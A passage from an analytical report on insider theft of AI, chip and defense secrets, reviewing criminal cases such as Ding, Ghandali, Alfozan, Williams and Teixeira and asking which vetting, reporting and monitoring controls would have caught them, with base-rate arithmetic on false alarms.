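Ding could easily have lost a clearance despite the acquittal, because adjudicators resolve doubts against the clearance holder and could have acted on evidence that fell short in Chhabria's court. A secret role at a foreign competitor and a false statement to his employer would have been serious concerns on their own.

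But a system built around foreign ties would still miss part of the risk. Ding seems to have wanted to get rich from a start-up, and he could have founded one in California with the same files. Google would have lost the same secrets, and border records would have shown no long trip to China.

Trade secrets stolen for a private buyer can still benefit a foreign state later. Ding's interest in government customers appears to have grown after he had the documents, as his company looked for business. Vetting him in 2022 could not have revealed a plan he had not yet made, but Google's logs could have shown that he was copying documents, whatever he meant to do with them.

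## Other criminal cases over AI technology

Linwei Ding uploaded files over a network that his employer was logging. In 2026, prosecutors brought two cases involving methods that leave less evidence. In one, a married couple allegedly photographed chip designs on a computer screen, and in the other, an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder behind a television. Neither case has gone to trial, so most of the account below is based on prosecutors' allegations. The five questions from Ding's case (eligibility, reporting, record checks, monitoring and timing) apply to both.

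Prosecutors have brought other cases over AI technology, including some against self-driving car engineers from Waymo and Apple. A few recent cases can show how a control might fail, but not how often it does.

### The chip engineers and the trip to Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in San Jose indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, who all lived together. They face one count of conspiracy, twelve of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and one of obstruction. Prosecutors say the couple opened stolen files in Iran, but no one is charged with economic espionage, so prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone meant to help the Iranian government.

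The Google files were about Tensor, the processor in the company's Pixel phones, and most described its security and cryptography. Their connection to AI is fairly thin. One of the four categories of secrets in the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment is training material on the chip's components, including its machine learning accelerator.

| Date | What prosecutors allege | What Google did |
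|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Samaneh starts sending Google files to a foreign messaging service | Logged transfers of this kind |
| March to June 2022 | Soroor, an intern, sends more than 35 files to the same service | Logged transfers of this kind |
| June 2022 | Soroor's internship ends | Detected that she had copied files to a personal USB drive |
| July 2023 | Samaneh has now sent more than 300 files | Detected the uploads, interviewed her and then cut off her access |
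| August 18, 2023 | Samaneh signs a false statement that she shared the files with nobody | Did not restore her access |
| September 2023 | | Fired her |
| December 2023 | Samaneh photographs Khosravi's work screen the night before they fly to Iran | |

The messaging channels had the three defendants' first names in their titles. Some of the files later turned up on work devices at two other technology companies, where Khosravi and Soroor worked, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The indictment doesn't name Khosravi's employer, but Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* notes that the company made Snapdragon chips, a Qualcomm brand.

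Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026. By then all three defendants were free on bond, and a judge had agreed to lift their house arrest. Each theft or conspiracy count carries up to ten years in prison, and the obstruction count carries up to twenty.

### What exposed them, and what could have done so sooner

Google's own software caught both sisters. It detected Soroor's activity in the month her internship ended, about three months after she allegedly began taking files. Samaneh allegedly kept taking files for almost two years.

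The alert about Soroor's USB drive was probably Google's best chance to catch Samaneh earlier. Soroor signed a statement that she had deleted everything and sent nothing to anyone outside the company. If prosecutors are right, this was false, and Google's logs could have shown it because they covered transfers to the messaging service. A wider search for employees sending files to that service might then have led to Samaneh, who had been doing so for about ten months and was not caught for another 13 months.

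Google's hiring records also linked the sisters, since Samaneh had repeatedly referred Soroor for a job. An insider threat program that combined the USB alert with those records might have examined Samaneh next. Many employees would reasonably object to an investigation that began because a relative had copied files. Searching by destination would have been fairer and, on the prosecutors' account, just as effective.

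Google accepted signed statements from Soroor, Samaneh and, four months after Samaneh's, Ding. Ding's was false, and prosecutors say the sisters' were too. Such a statement is easy to get and can help a prosecutor later, but it gives the company no control over copies it doesn't know about. It also has less legal force than a security questionnaire, because lying to a private employer is not in itself a federal crime, as lying to a government agency is.

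### Whether clearance rules would have helped

Samaneh became a US citizen in about 2018, so she could have held an ordinary clearance if her job had required one. Khosravi was a permanent resident and Soroor was on a student visa, so neither was eligible for one.

Samaneh might not have passed the clearance process. Adjudicators would have considered her ties to her husband, a former lieutenant in the Iranian army, and to her sister. But losing a clearance would not have kept her away from Tensor.

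If she had held a security clearance, SEAD 3 would have required her to report close ties with foreign nationals, including permanent residents. Google already knew about both relatives from her referrals. Prosecutors say Google's secrets ended up on her husband's work computer at another American chip designer, but she would not have had to report his job because the foreign business rule doesn't cover work for a US company.

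Travel records are the only automated check likely to have shown anything, and they would have come too late to help Google. The couple flew to Iran about five months after Google caught Samaneh's uploads and about three months after it fired her.

The trip to Iran would have been a more useful warning for Khosravi's employer. Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of his screen the night before they left, and the photographs were opened on one of her devices in Iran. An employee with a clearance would have had to file an itinerary before leaving. Khosravi had no clearance and no such duty, but if he had filed one, his employer could have seen where he was going and limited what he could open. The company, where he worked until August 2025, recorded the internet addresses from which staff logged in, so if he used its systems in Iran, its logs should have shown a foreign connection.

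After leaving Google, both sisters went to work for the same technology company. If Samaneh had held a clearance, a contractor that wanted her for classified work might have learned of her uploads through Google's report to DCSA. A company hiring her for commercial work would have had no reason to ask DCSA about her and would have had to rely on what she and Google chose to tell it.

The indictment also suggests a gap in the defenses of companies that receive stolen secrets. Khosravi had signed an agreement with his employer not to bring in anyone else's confidential information. Data-loss prevention software mostly looks for files leaving a company, so the company may not notice when a competitor's secrets arrive on one of its laptops. It could then face questions about whether it used them.

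### A recorder in an OpenAI conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into one of the television's USB ports. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

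On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say cameras showed him near the room, which he had no authority to use, on several dates before staff found the recorder. On October 5, he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. According to the summary of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), security staff that day opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder.

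Alfozan is charged with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

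Officials have described the case as a matter of national security, but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or trade secret theft. They say he was in frequent contact with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family, and that a Saudi military official booked flights for his family. He was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. At a hearing on November 24, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The defense had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

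The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail. They said investigators had found dozens of meeting recordings, with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They said many of them may contain trade secrets. The court was due to hear the request on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for January 20, 2027, before Vince Chhabria, the judge who threw out Ding's espionage convictions.

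If the device behind the television was Alfozan's first attempt, OpenAI found it within two days, but if he had already recorded dozens of meetings, most of the damage was done before OpenAI found it.

### Which controls could have found the recorder

As a Saudi national, Alfozan could not have held an ordinary clearance, so the insider threat rules would not have covered him, even though OpenAI probably has a facility clearance. If it does, it had to report possible espionage to the FBI, but only once it knew about a problem. That duty therefore could not have helped anyone find the recorder.

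If Alfozan, the engineer, had been a US citizen with a clearance, he would probably have had to report a continuing relationship with a Saudi royal, depending on how close it was. Prosecutors say that in May 2026 the royal told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that Alfozan agreed. An honest report that month would have reached OpenAI's security officer at least four months before anyone found the device. It would also have described something ordinary, since governments and companies around the world are trying to recruit AI engineers.

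He would also have had to report the flight to Riyadh. On its own, a one-way ticket could have meant a move home, but a security officer who knew about the recorder would have found it suspicious. The automated travel check would not have helped, because border records show a departure only after the person has left.

Computer monitoring might have picked up some of the preparation. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Employees ask the same questions when they book meetings, so an alert based on them would constantly raise false alarms. The more revealing searches, on how to build a recorder that starts when people speak and encrypts what it saves, allegedly went through his wife's account with an AI chatbot. An employer can't normally see a spouse's account.

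Staff found one device behind a television and the other in a bag. Regular searches of executive meeting rooms would be an inexpensive way to find such devices without relying on chance. A lock that records who enters would also help, if someone checked the entries against the list of people who are supposed to be there.

### What file monitoring cannot see

After Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access, she and her husband allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months. Prosecutors say they did this to avoid detection. Photographing a screen sends nothing over the company's network, so the software that detected Samaneh's uploads would not have logged it.

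A less well-known case involved the same method. Guy Galanti, a senior manager at an Arizona company that services chip-testing machines, secretly sent photographs of a new design, along with information and software, to a man who ran a competitor in Taiwan. The design helps machines find tiny defects in glass wafers, so it is only loosely related to AI. Galanti pleaded guilty to conspiracy and in June 2026 was sentenced to time served, a little over nine months, and three years of supervised release, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. It is unclear how he was caught.

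Galanti's case is also the only one of the three where a financial check looks at all promising. He and his partner created fake invoices to cover the transfer and possible payments to him. A payment from a foreign competitor might have prompted a bank to file a report, though a convincing invoice is meant to prevent that.

Companies can guard against cameras by keeping phones out of the rooms where people view the most valuable designs, although that does little about an engineer who works from home. They can also log which documents people open. Such a log would help reveal an engineer who suddenly reads 200 specifications outside her own project, but not one who photographs the documents she needs for her job.

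Photographing a screen is an impractical way to steal a large AI model. If a screen can clearly display 2,000 numbers at a time, copying a model with 100 billion weights would take 50 million photographs. Thieves can photograph a chip specification or a page of training code, or record an executive explaining which research idea worked. But to steal the model itself, they still have to move a very large file, which a company is much more likely to notice.

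### Departures and motives

Many companies look hardest at employees who have just resigned. In these cases, that scrutiny would have come late or not at all. Google caught Samaneh Ghandali and fired her before she could resign. Ding gave notice almost eight months after his main uploads ended. Alfozan had a ticket home for a date two weeks after the recorder was allegedly installed, but a company learns about a ticket only if the employee mentions it.

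Soroor Ghandali's case is the exception, because Google detected her USB copying in the month her internship ended. Internships have known end dates, so a company could easily schedule a review of every intern's transfers in the last week, including those to messaging services. When permanent staff resign, that is still a good reason to search the logs, provided the search covers the previous year or two and not just the final month.

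The motives vary more than the word "espionage" suggests. Ding wanted to build a company. Galanti was helping a competitor and apparently stood to be paid for it. Prosecutors in the Google chip case must prove that the defendants intended to benefit someone other than the trade secrets' owner, who could be another employer or the defendants themselves. The judge and the prosecutors disagree mainly about what Alfozan's motive was, if he did it.

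Security staff can act without knowing who is going to benefit. OpenAI could remove a recorder, and Google could cut off an account. Vetting, by contrast, tries to predict which people will steal, and here it would have had to pick out a would-be founder, a manager with a friend in Taiwan and a family of chip engineers.

### The thefts that never reach court

Thefts reach the court record only if someone discovers them, the company reports them and prosecutors bring charges, and each of those steps affects which kinds of theft are in the sample.

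Differences in detection probably distort the court record the most. If thieves commit 100 thefts by uploading files and 100 by photographing screens, and companies catch 40 of the uploaders but only four of the photographers, uploading will appear ten times as common in court cases even though the two are equally common. In the Google chip case, the photographs came to light after the uploads had made Samaneh a suspect. An engineer who had only photographed screens might never have been caught.

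The same problem affects the finding that company logs expose most thieves. Google caught both sisters through its logs, which later showed the full extent of Ding's uploads. This is evidence that logging works on people who upload files, but it is little evidence about people who steal in other ways. Long thefts that are still going on are also missing from these cases, so the delays, which range from three months to almost two years, may be shorter than the true average.

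Some companies that discover a theft prefer to keep it quiet, because a prosecution can embarrass them, take years and reveal details about the technology they want to protect. They might instead fire the person, demand the files back or sue. Prosecutors also have limited time and may prefer cases with a foreign connection. The office's national security section is handling the Google chip case. If an engineer takes the same files to a local company, the dispute may never become a criminal case. That would make foreign-born engineers look like a larger share of the problem than they are.

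The cases are still useful, because even one can show that an engineer could sign a false statement and keep the files, or that a travel check would have come too late. But prosecutions can't show how many thieves got away, and without that number nobody can calculate what share of thefts any control would stop.

### The cases by control

The table treats the allegations in the two pending cases as true in order to test the controls.

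| | Google chip engineers | Alfozan | Galanti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Awaiting trial as of March 2026 | Trial set for January 20, 2027 | Pleaded guilty, sentenced June 2026 |
| Eligible for an ordinary clearance | Samaneh only | No | Probably not, as an Israeli citizen |
| Reports, if the person had been cleared and honest | Foreign relatives, trip to Iran | Saudi contacts, one-way flight | Ties to the Taiwanese competitor |
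| Record checks | Trip to Iran, after the uploads | Nothing before he left | Possibly suspicious payments |
| Monitoring the NISPOM rule requires | Nothing, because the files were commercial | Nothing | Nothing, unless the design was on a classified system |
| Monitoring a company could choose | Uploads and USB copying, but not photographs | Room searches, cameras and entry records | Messages and files on work accounts, but not photographs |
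| What exposed it | Google's software | Staff who found the recorder | Unclear |

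## How well the controls work on people they already cover

Most of the people in the AI cases had no security clearance, so testing the controls on them meant imagining that they did. Four defense and intelligence cases allow a more direct test, although even there the rules covered fewer people than one might expect.

| | Clearance | What he took | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams, executive at the contractor Trenchant | None on the public record | Hacking tools, which his lawyer says were not classified | Stolen code on sale abroad |
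| Chenguang Gong, engineer at HRL Laboratories | None on the public record | Missile-sensor designs | A check of his network activity |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Top Secret | Classified intelligence | The leak itself |
| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency | Top Secret | Classified intelligence | A tip to the FBI |

Only Teixeira and Laatsch were clearly subject to all the controls, and both worked for the government. The Williams and Gong cases show how controls perform at companies that do sensitive government work and have strong reasons to watch their staff.

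### The executive who oversaw the search for himself

Trenchant, a unit of the defense company L3Harris, builds tools that exploit flaws in phones and software, and sells them to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight of Trenchant's products and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly lists the Russian government among its customers. An FBI official called his employer a "cleared defense contractor" in the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

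It is less clear whether Williams himself held a US clearance. He is an Australian who moved to the United States on a work visa in 2023, so he could not have held an ordinary one. He had spent years at Australia's signals intelligence agency and had presumably passed its vetting. If he had no US clearance of any kind, the NISPOM rule did not cover him as a potential insider, even though he headed the business.

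Williams, an executive at Trenchant, worked behind stronger technical barriers than the engineers in the AI cases. Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), drawing on facts he admitted in court, reports that he copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or his employer. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity and logs on the network. The NISPOM rule limits access to logs on classified systems to privileged users, but that is little help if the thief is one of them.

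The first known warning came from outside the company, when the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had first contacted the Russian broker about two and a half years earlier. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* recounts that the company opened an inquiry and had Williams, whom it had just promoted to general manager, oversee the person conducting it. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device.

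In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer, who heard from colleagues that he was suspected of stealing tools for attacking the Chrome browser. Lawfare reported that he called himself "a scapegoat" and said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome tools. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while someone else took the blame, but they have not shown that he chose the suspect.

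That June, while the FBI was running its own investigation, Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000 and delivered it days before agents interviewed him. When they asked how a thief might have taken code off the network, he described the method he had used. In August they showed him his contracts with the broker and receipts for his payments, and he confessed.

His spending would have been a weak warning sign. He received about $1.3 million from the broker and bought watches, cars, expensive vacations and a share of a $1.5 million house. But Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period, so his colleagues had little reason to question his wealth. He took the broker's payments in cryptocurrency and moved them through several accounts before they reached a bank. A financial check might still have flagged the deposits, if anyone was running one.

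The inquiry was easier to fix, because L3Harris could have given it to investigators who did not answer to anyone with access to the stolen code. The NISPOM rule doesn't secure this independence, since a company's most senior manager appoints its insider threat official. An AI company that copied the rule would have the same problem if it needed to investigate its head of research.

A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and he must pay $11.3 million in restitution, Zero Day reported. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

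### The engineer whose best files were already gone

Gong's employer caught him copying files and fired him within two weeks of his resignation, which looks at first like a success for monitoring. HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, confirmed to Courthouse News that it was the employer. It had hired him in January 2023, less than three months before he resigned, to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. The sensors detect missile launches from space and help aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles.

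No public source shows that Gong held a clearance. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Neyman, 2024) describes export-controlled and proprietary files but does not mention classified ones. It quotes the phrase "a cleared government facility", but the company Gong joined next used those words to describe itself, not him. He became a US citizen in 2011, so he could have applied for a clearance if a job had required one.

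| Date in 2023 | What Gong did |
|---|---|
| March 30 | Starts copying files from his work laptop to personal drives |
| March 31 | Copies more than 760 files to a first Western Digital drive |
| By April 5 | Accepts a job at a competitor |
| April 6 to 10 | Copies more than 900 files to a second Western Digital drive |
| April 14 | Resigns |
| April 25 | Is still copying files to a Verbatim flash drive |
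| April 26 | HRL searches his office, finds the flash drive, questions him and fires him |

HRL's security director told the FBI that the company monitored Gong's network activity and discovered the transfers, apparently after Gong gave notice. The search recovered one flash drive, which he was still using. The FBI never found two others, which held about 1,700 files, including complete blueprints for HRL's chips. Gong last copied files to those two drives four days before he resigned. Checking people who resign is sensible, and here it worked quickly, but it began too late to protect the most valuable files.

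HRL could have set an alert to go off earlier, whenever someone transferred blueprints to a laptop as Gong did. Honest engineers would hardly ever have triggered it. The blueprints were on a separate system, and Gong had to run scripts to pack them into archives, then use another program to transfer them. His supervisor said someone like Gong had no legitimate business reason to do this. The files were useless on the laptop without design software whose licenses cost over $100,000. HRL also banned personal drives, but his laptop evidently accepted them.

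A background investigation might have found earlier warnings. Between about 2014 and 2022, Gong applied repeatedly to Chinese government "talent programs", which recruit experts from abroad, and stressed the military uses of the chips he proposed to develop. The organizers of two conferences subsidized his trips to China in 2019. He also had a Chinese passport and a Bank of China account. A clearance holder would have had to report the trips and the passport, and one with Top Secret access would also have had to report the account. But Gong at first denied making any talent program applications when FBI agents asked about them, so he might well have left them off a form. Border records would have shown only occasional trips to China, where he was born.

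He also kept his previous job for at least his first month at HRL. He told that employer that he needed to be in China with his father, but he was working in California. SEAD 3 does not cover second jobs at American companies.

HRL warned Gong's new employer, a competitor, which fired him around May 10, nine days after he started. He received a 46-month prison sentence in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

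### The supervisors who did not report

Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman at a National Guard base in Massachusetts, shared top-secret intelligence, including material on the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

His case is the best test of reporting by colleagues, because he worked in an intelligence unit where people had clearances and a duty to report. The Air Force inspector general's report said some members of the unit knew of "as many as four separate instances" of questionable activity, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. They saw him seeking out intelligence. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was giving the intelligence to anyone.

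The incidents that someone should have reported took place between July 2022 and January 2023, according to The Independent, with the first about nine months before his arrest. A report that summer would have given security officials time to cut off his access before many of the documents he leaked existed.

Most of the people who knew about the incidents knew only some of the details. A smaller group knew more, and the inspector general found that three of them understood their duty to report but intentionally did not, Task & Purpose reported. They feared how security officials would react. Concerns stayed within the squadron, so no insider threat office could connect the four incidents.

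The fear those three felt makes some sense, because a report can end a colleague's career. A supervisor who thinks a young airman is merely too curious may prefer to warn him in private. People are probably more willing to report a colleague if they expect a measured response, such as a conversation and a review of the colleague's access. An AI company that wanted engineers to report odd downloads would have the same difficulty, especially if they assumed that security staff would march the person out of the building.

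The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty and relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also took the intelligence group off its mission. Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, summarizes the main contributing causes as the intentional failure to report and the unit's poor security culture. Both are hard to detect by inspecting training certificates.

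### The insider threat specialist

Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) as a civilian in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to special access programs, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary Top Secret material, according to JNS.

In March 2025, Laatsch sent an email that criticized the Trump administration and offered classified information to a "friendly foreign government", according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The Washington Post identified the country as Germany, ClearanceJobs reported. After the FBI received a tip, an undercover agent posed as the foreign government's representative. Laatsch copied classified material from his workspace and left it at an agreed place for the agent to collect. The FBI arrested him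 on May 29, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

According to the public accounts, the investigation began with the tip, and none mentions an earlier warning from a colleague, a computer alert or a vetting check. This is fairly weak evidence against DIA's controls, because prosecutors write court papers to prove a crime and don't need to explain what an agency's software detected or missed. Still, the FBI learned of Laatsch because he contacted someone. There might have been no tip if he had copied documents and kept them, or if the recipient had quietly accepted his offer.

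Continuous vetting would have had trouble detecting his motive, because arrest records, credit reports and border crossings do not show that an employee has turned against the government. An agency could try to collect its staff's political opinions, but strong opinions are common, so it would end up investigating many loyal people who disliked the president.

Laatsch, like Williams, worked close to the systems meant to detect insider threats. Someone has to run those systems, and that person learns what they record. An organization can reduce this risk by sending a copy of the logs to a separate team and requiring two people to approve any change to the monitoring.

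### Where the successes are

These cases make the controls look bad partly because they come from prosecutions, and a control that works well may prevent a theft altogether, leaving nothing to prosecute.

The published successes are mostly partial, and none of the following is a clean example of someone losing access before taking anything. HRL caught Gong while he was still copying files, and its warning led to his removal from a second sensitive job within days. The FBI arranged for one of its own agents to receive the documents Laatsch left for a foreign government. Google's software stopped Samaneh Ghandali's uploads, though prosecutors say she then switched to taking photographs.

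Vetting alerts have found problems early. DCSA's 2021 figures included 19,000 valid alerts about matters that nobody had reported. But there is no way to know how many of those people would have gone on to steal secrets. If an alert about gambling debts leads the government to suspend an engineer's access, we can't tell whether she would have sold designs to pay the debts or taken a second job and paid them off.

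Companies and security officials also have practical reasons to stay silent. Vetting files are private, and a company that eases out an employee it suspects risks a lawsuit if it discusses him in public. Security officials don't want future thieves to learn which alerts caught earlier ones. Much of the detail can stay secret even in court. In Williams's case, the judge sealed statements from Trenchant and the intelligence agencies about the harm he had done and closed part of the sentencing hearing, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes anonymized decisions on contractors' clearances, but these cover only people who contested the government's case.

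Investigators also sometimes have a reason not to stop a suspect as early as they could. If DIA had removed Laatsch's access in March 2025, he might have lost his job without ever handing over a document. The undercover operation took longer and produced a conviction, which is why the case is public.

False alarms are just as hard to count. The Trenchant developer's firing became known because he spoke to a reporter and his boss later turned out to be the thief. Another employee who lost a job over a mistaken suspicion might have signed a confidentiality agreement and moved on. The public record therefore leaves out many of the people the controls stopped and many of the people they harmed, and neither number can be reliably estimated from four well-known cases.

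### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector will mostly flag innocent people if thieves are rare. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows how many of a given company's employees are stealing from it.

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom two are thieves. Its software reviews everyone once a year and flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. On average it will flag 1.8 thieves and about 100 innocent people, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged are thieves.

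Most of the flags are wrong because the company has only two thieves and 9,998 honest employees, and 1 percent of the honest employees is about 100 people. Many people find this surprising because a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate sound accurate. If the company had 20 thieves instead of two, about 15 percent of the same software's flags would be right.

Combining signals can help a lot. Before any flag, the odds that an employee is a thief are 2 to 9,998, or about 1 to 5,000. A thief is 90 times as likely as an honest person to trigger the flag, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 56. If a second signal is equally good and independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 1.6 to 1, which makes someone with both flags more likely than not to be a thief.

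Two signals are independent if honest staff who trigger one are no more likely than other honest staff to trigger the other, and the same is true among thieves. Signals are often not independent. An honest engineer may copy her personal files, work odd hours and take a long trip, all because she is about to change jobs. The third row of the table shows the result if a fifth of the honest staff who trigger the first signal also trigger the second.

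| What the company acts on | Thieves flagged, out of 2 | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Both signals, if independent | 1.6 | 1 | 62% |
| Both signals, if they often occur together | 1.6 | 20 | 7.5% |
| Either signal | 2.0 | 199 | 1.0% |

Requiring both signals before acting misses a few more thieves than relying on one. Acting on either signal catches nearly all of them but doubles the number of innocent people under suspicion. A company that buys a second detection tool and simply adds its alerts to the existing ones therefore makes the problem of false alarms worse.

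A computer alert is usually best combined with a different kind of record, such as a colleague's report or evidence of an undisclosed foreign job. That is why Teixeira's unit did so much damage by not reporting four incidents to anyone outside the unit.

A narrow signal can do even better. Suppose an alert for the odd file transfer that Gong used catches only half of thieves but flags just one honest employee in 100,000. At the same company, it would flag one thief on average and about 0.1 innocent people, so roughly nine in ten flags would be right. Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching a slightly larger share of thieves. But someone has to know the company's systems well enough to write the rule, and a thief who uses another route will not trigger it.

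A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth checking. If an analyst needs two hours to check each of 102 flags, the work takes about five working weeks a year, which is manageable for a company with 10,000 employees. A quiet check of the logs does little harm to an innocent engineer, but if the company treats the flag as proof and suspends her, she can lose her job.

The workload also depends on how often the software assesses each person. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff every working day instead of every year, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, or 25,000 a year. A vendor's claim of a "1 percent false positive rate" means little until the buyer knows whether the rate is daily or annual.

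### What the research on automated detection can and cannot show

Researchers have trained many machine learning systems to detect malicious insiders from computer logs, and some report almost perfect scores. Most of these systems rely on synthetic data because companies rarely release employees' emails and browsing records. Even a company that shared them would have few confirmed thieves for a system to learn from.

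The standard test data comes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which generated logs of logins, emails, web visits, file use and removable drives for imaginary companies. In one scripted scenario, an employee browses job sites, approaches a competitor and then uses a thumb drive far more than usual before leaving. Gong did roughly this, so the scenarios are plausible. But scripted behavior leaves regular traces, and software can learn to recognize the script.

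The proportion of thieves in the test data is also unrealistically high. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. The detector from the example above, with its 90 percent and 1 percent rates, would flag 63 of them and about nine innocent people, so 87 percent of its flags would be right. At the company with two thieves among 10,000 staff, under 2 percent were right. Someone who read only the test results could easily expect the software to work far better in an office than it would.

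Jiongchi Yu and colleagues tried to produce more realistic data in *Chimera* (2025). They used AI language models to play the employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. The simulated staff held meetings, wrote to one another and planned their own days, while some carried out attacks of 15 types, including theft of intellectual property. Existing detection methods had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the new data, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data. (F1 combines the share of attacks a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1.)

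The drop suggests that easy data accounted for much of the near-perfect results. The new figure doesn't predict performance at a real company either, because language models also invented the people in that data, and real employees have habits and excuses that a simulation is unlikely to include. A better test would run the software silently on a company's own logs for several months and count how many flags its analysts could explain innocently. This would measure false alarms well but missed thieves much less well, because the company would not know who they were.

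All of these systems also work only if the theft leaves a trace in the logs they analyze, and photographing a screen leaves none. Williams could read his employer's logs, and software trained on the activity of staff who don't know what it flags may do badly against someone who does.

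## Excluding non-citizens: what it would have prevented and what it costs

A company doesn't need to detect a thief who never had access to its secrets. Some of the people accused of stealing AI technology could not have held US security clearances, so it is tempting to conclude that a clearance requirement would have stopped them. The argument has three premises:

1. Only US citizens can hold clearances, and the government rarely lets anyone else see classified information.
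2. Several of the people accused of stealing AI technology were foreign nationals.
3. The technology would have been off limits to anyone without a clearance.

The first two premises are true. For most commercial files, the third would be true only if the law changed. If it were true, the conclusion would follow without anyone having to notice an upload or an unreported trip. Linwei Ding's citizenship alone would have kept him away from Google's chip designs, as it would have every honest engineer at the company with Chinese citizenship.

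### The cases it would have prevented

The table applies a citizens-only rule to the people in the earlier cases. It assumes the allegations against the four awaiting trial are true.

| Person | Citizenship at the time | Would the rule have kept the person out? |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Chinese | Yes |
| Samaneh Ghandali | US, since about 2018 | No |
| Soroor Ghandali | Foreign, on a student visa | Yes |
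| Mohammadjavad Khosravi | Foreign, permanent resident | Yes |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Saudi | Yes, if it covered his job |
| Guy Galanti | Israeli | Probably |
| Peter Williams | Australian | Yes, if it also covered the Sydney office |
| Chenguang Gong | US, since 2011 | No |
| Jack Teixeira | US | No |
| Nathan Laatsch | US | No |

The rule would have excluded four of the first five people, who come from the three main AI cases. No other control performs as well. Ding would have had no files to upload, whether or not anyone read Google's logs.

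A citizens-only rule would not have stopped the exception, Samaneh Ghandali, who allegedly sent about 90% of the Google files that the two sisters uploaded.

Three of the four people in the defense cases were citizens, as expected in a field that mostly employs citizens. AI companies hire many non-citizens. Because the two workforces differ, the table can't show whether citizens or non-citizens are more likely to steal.

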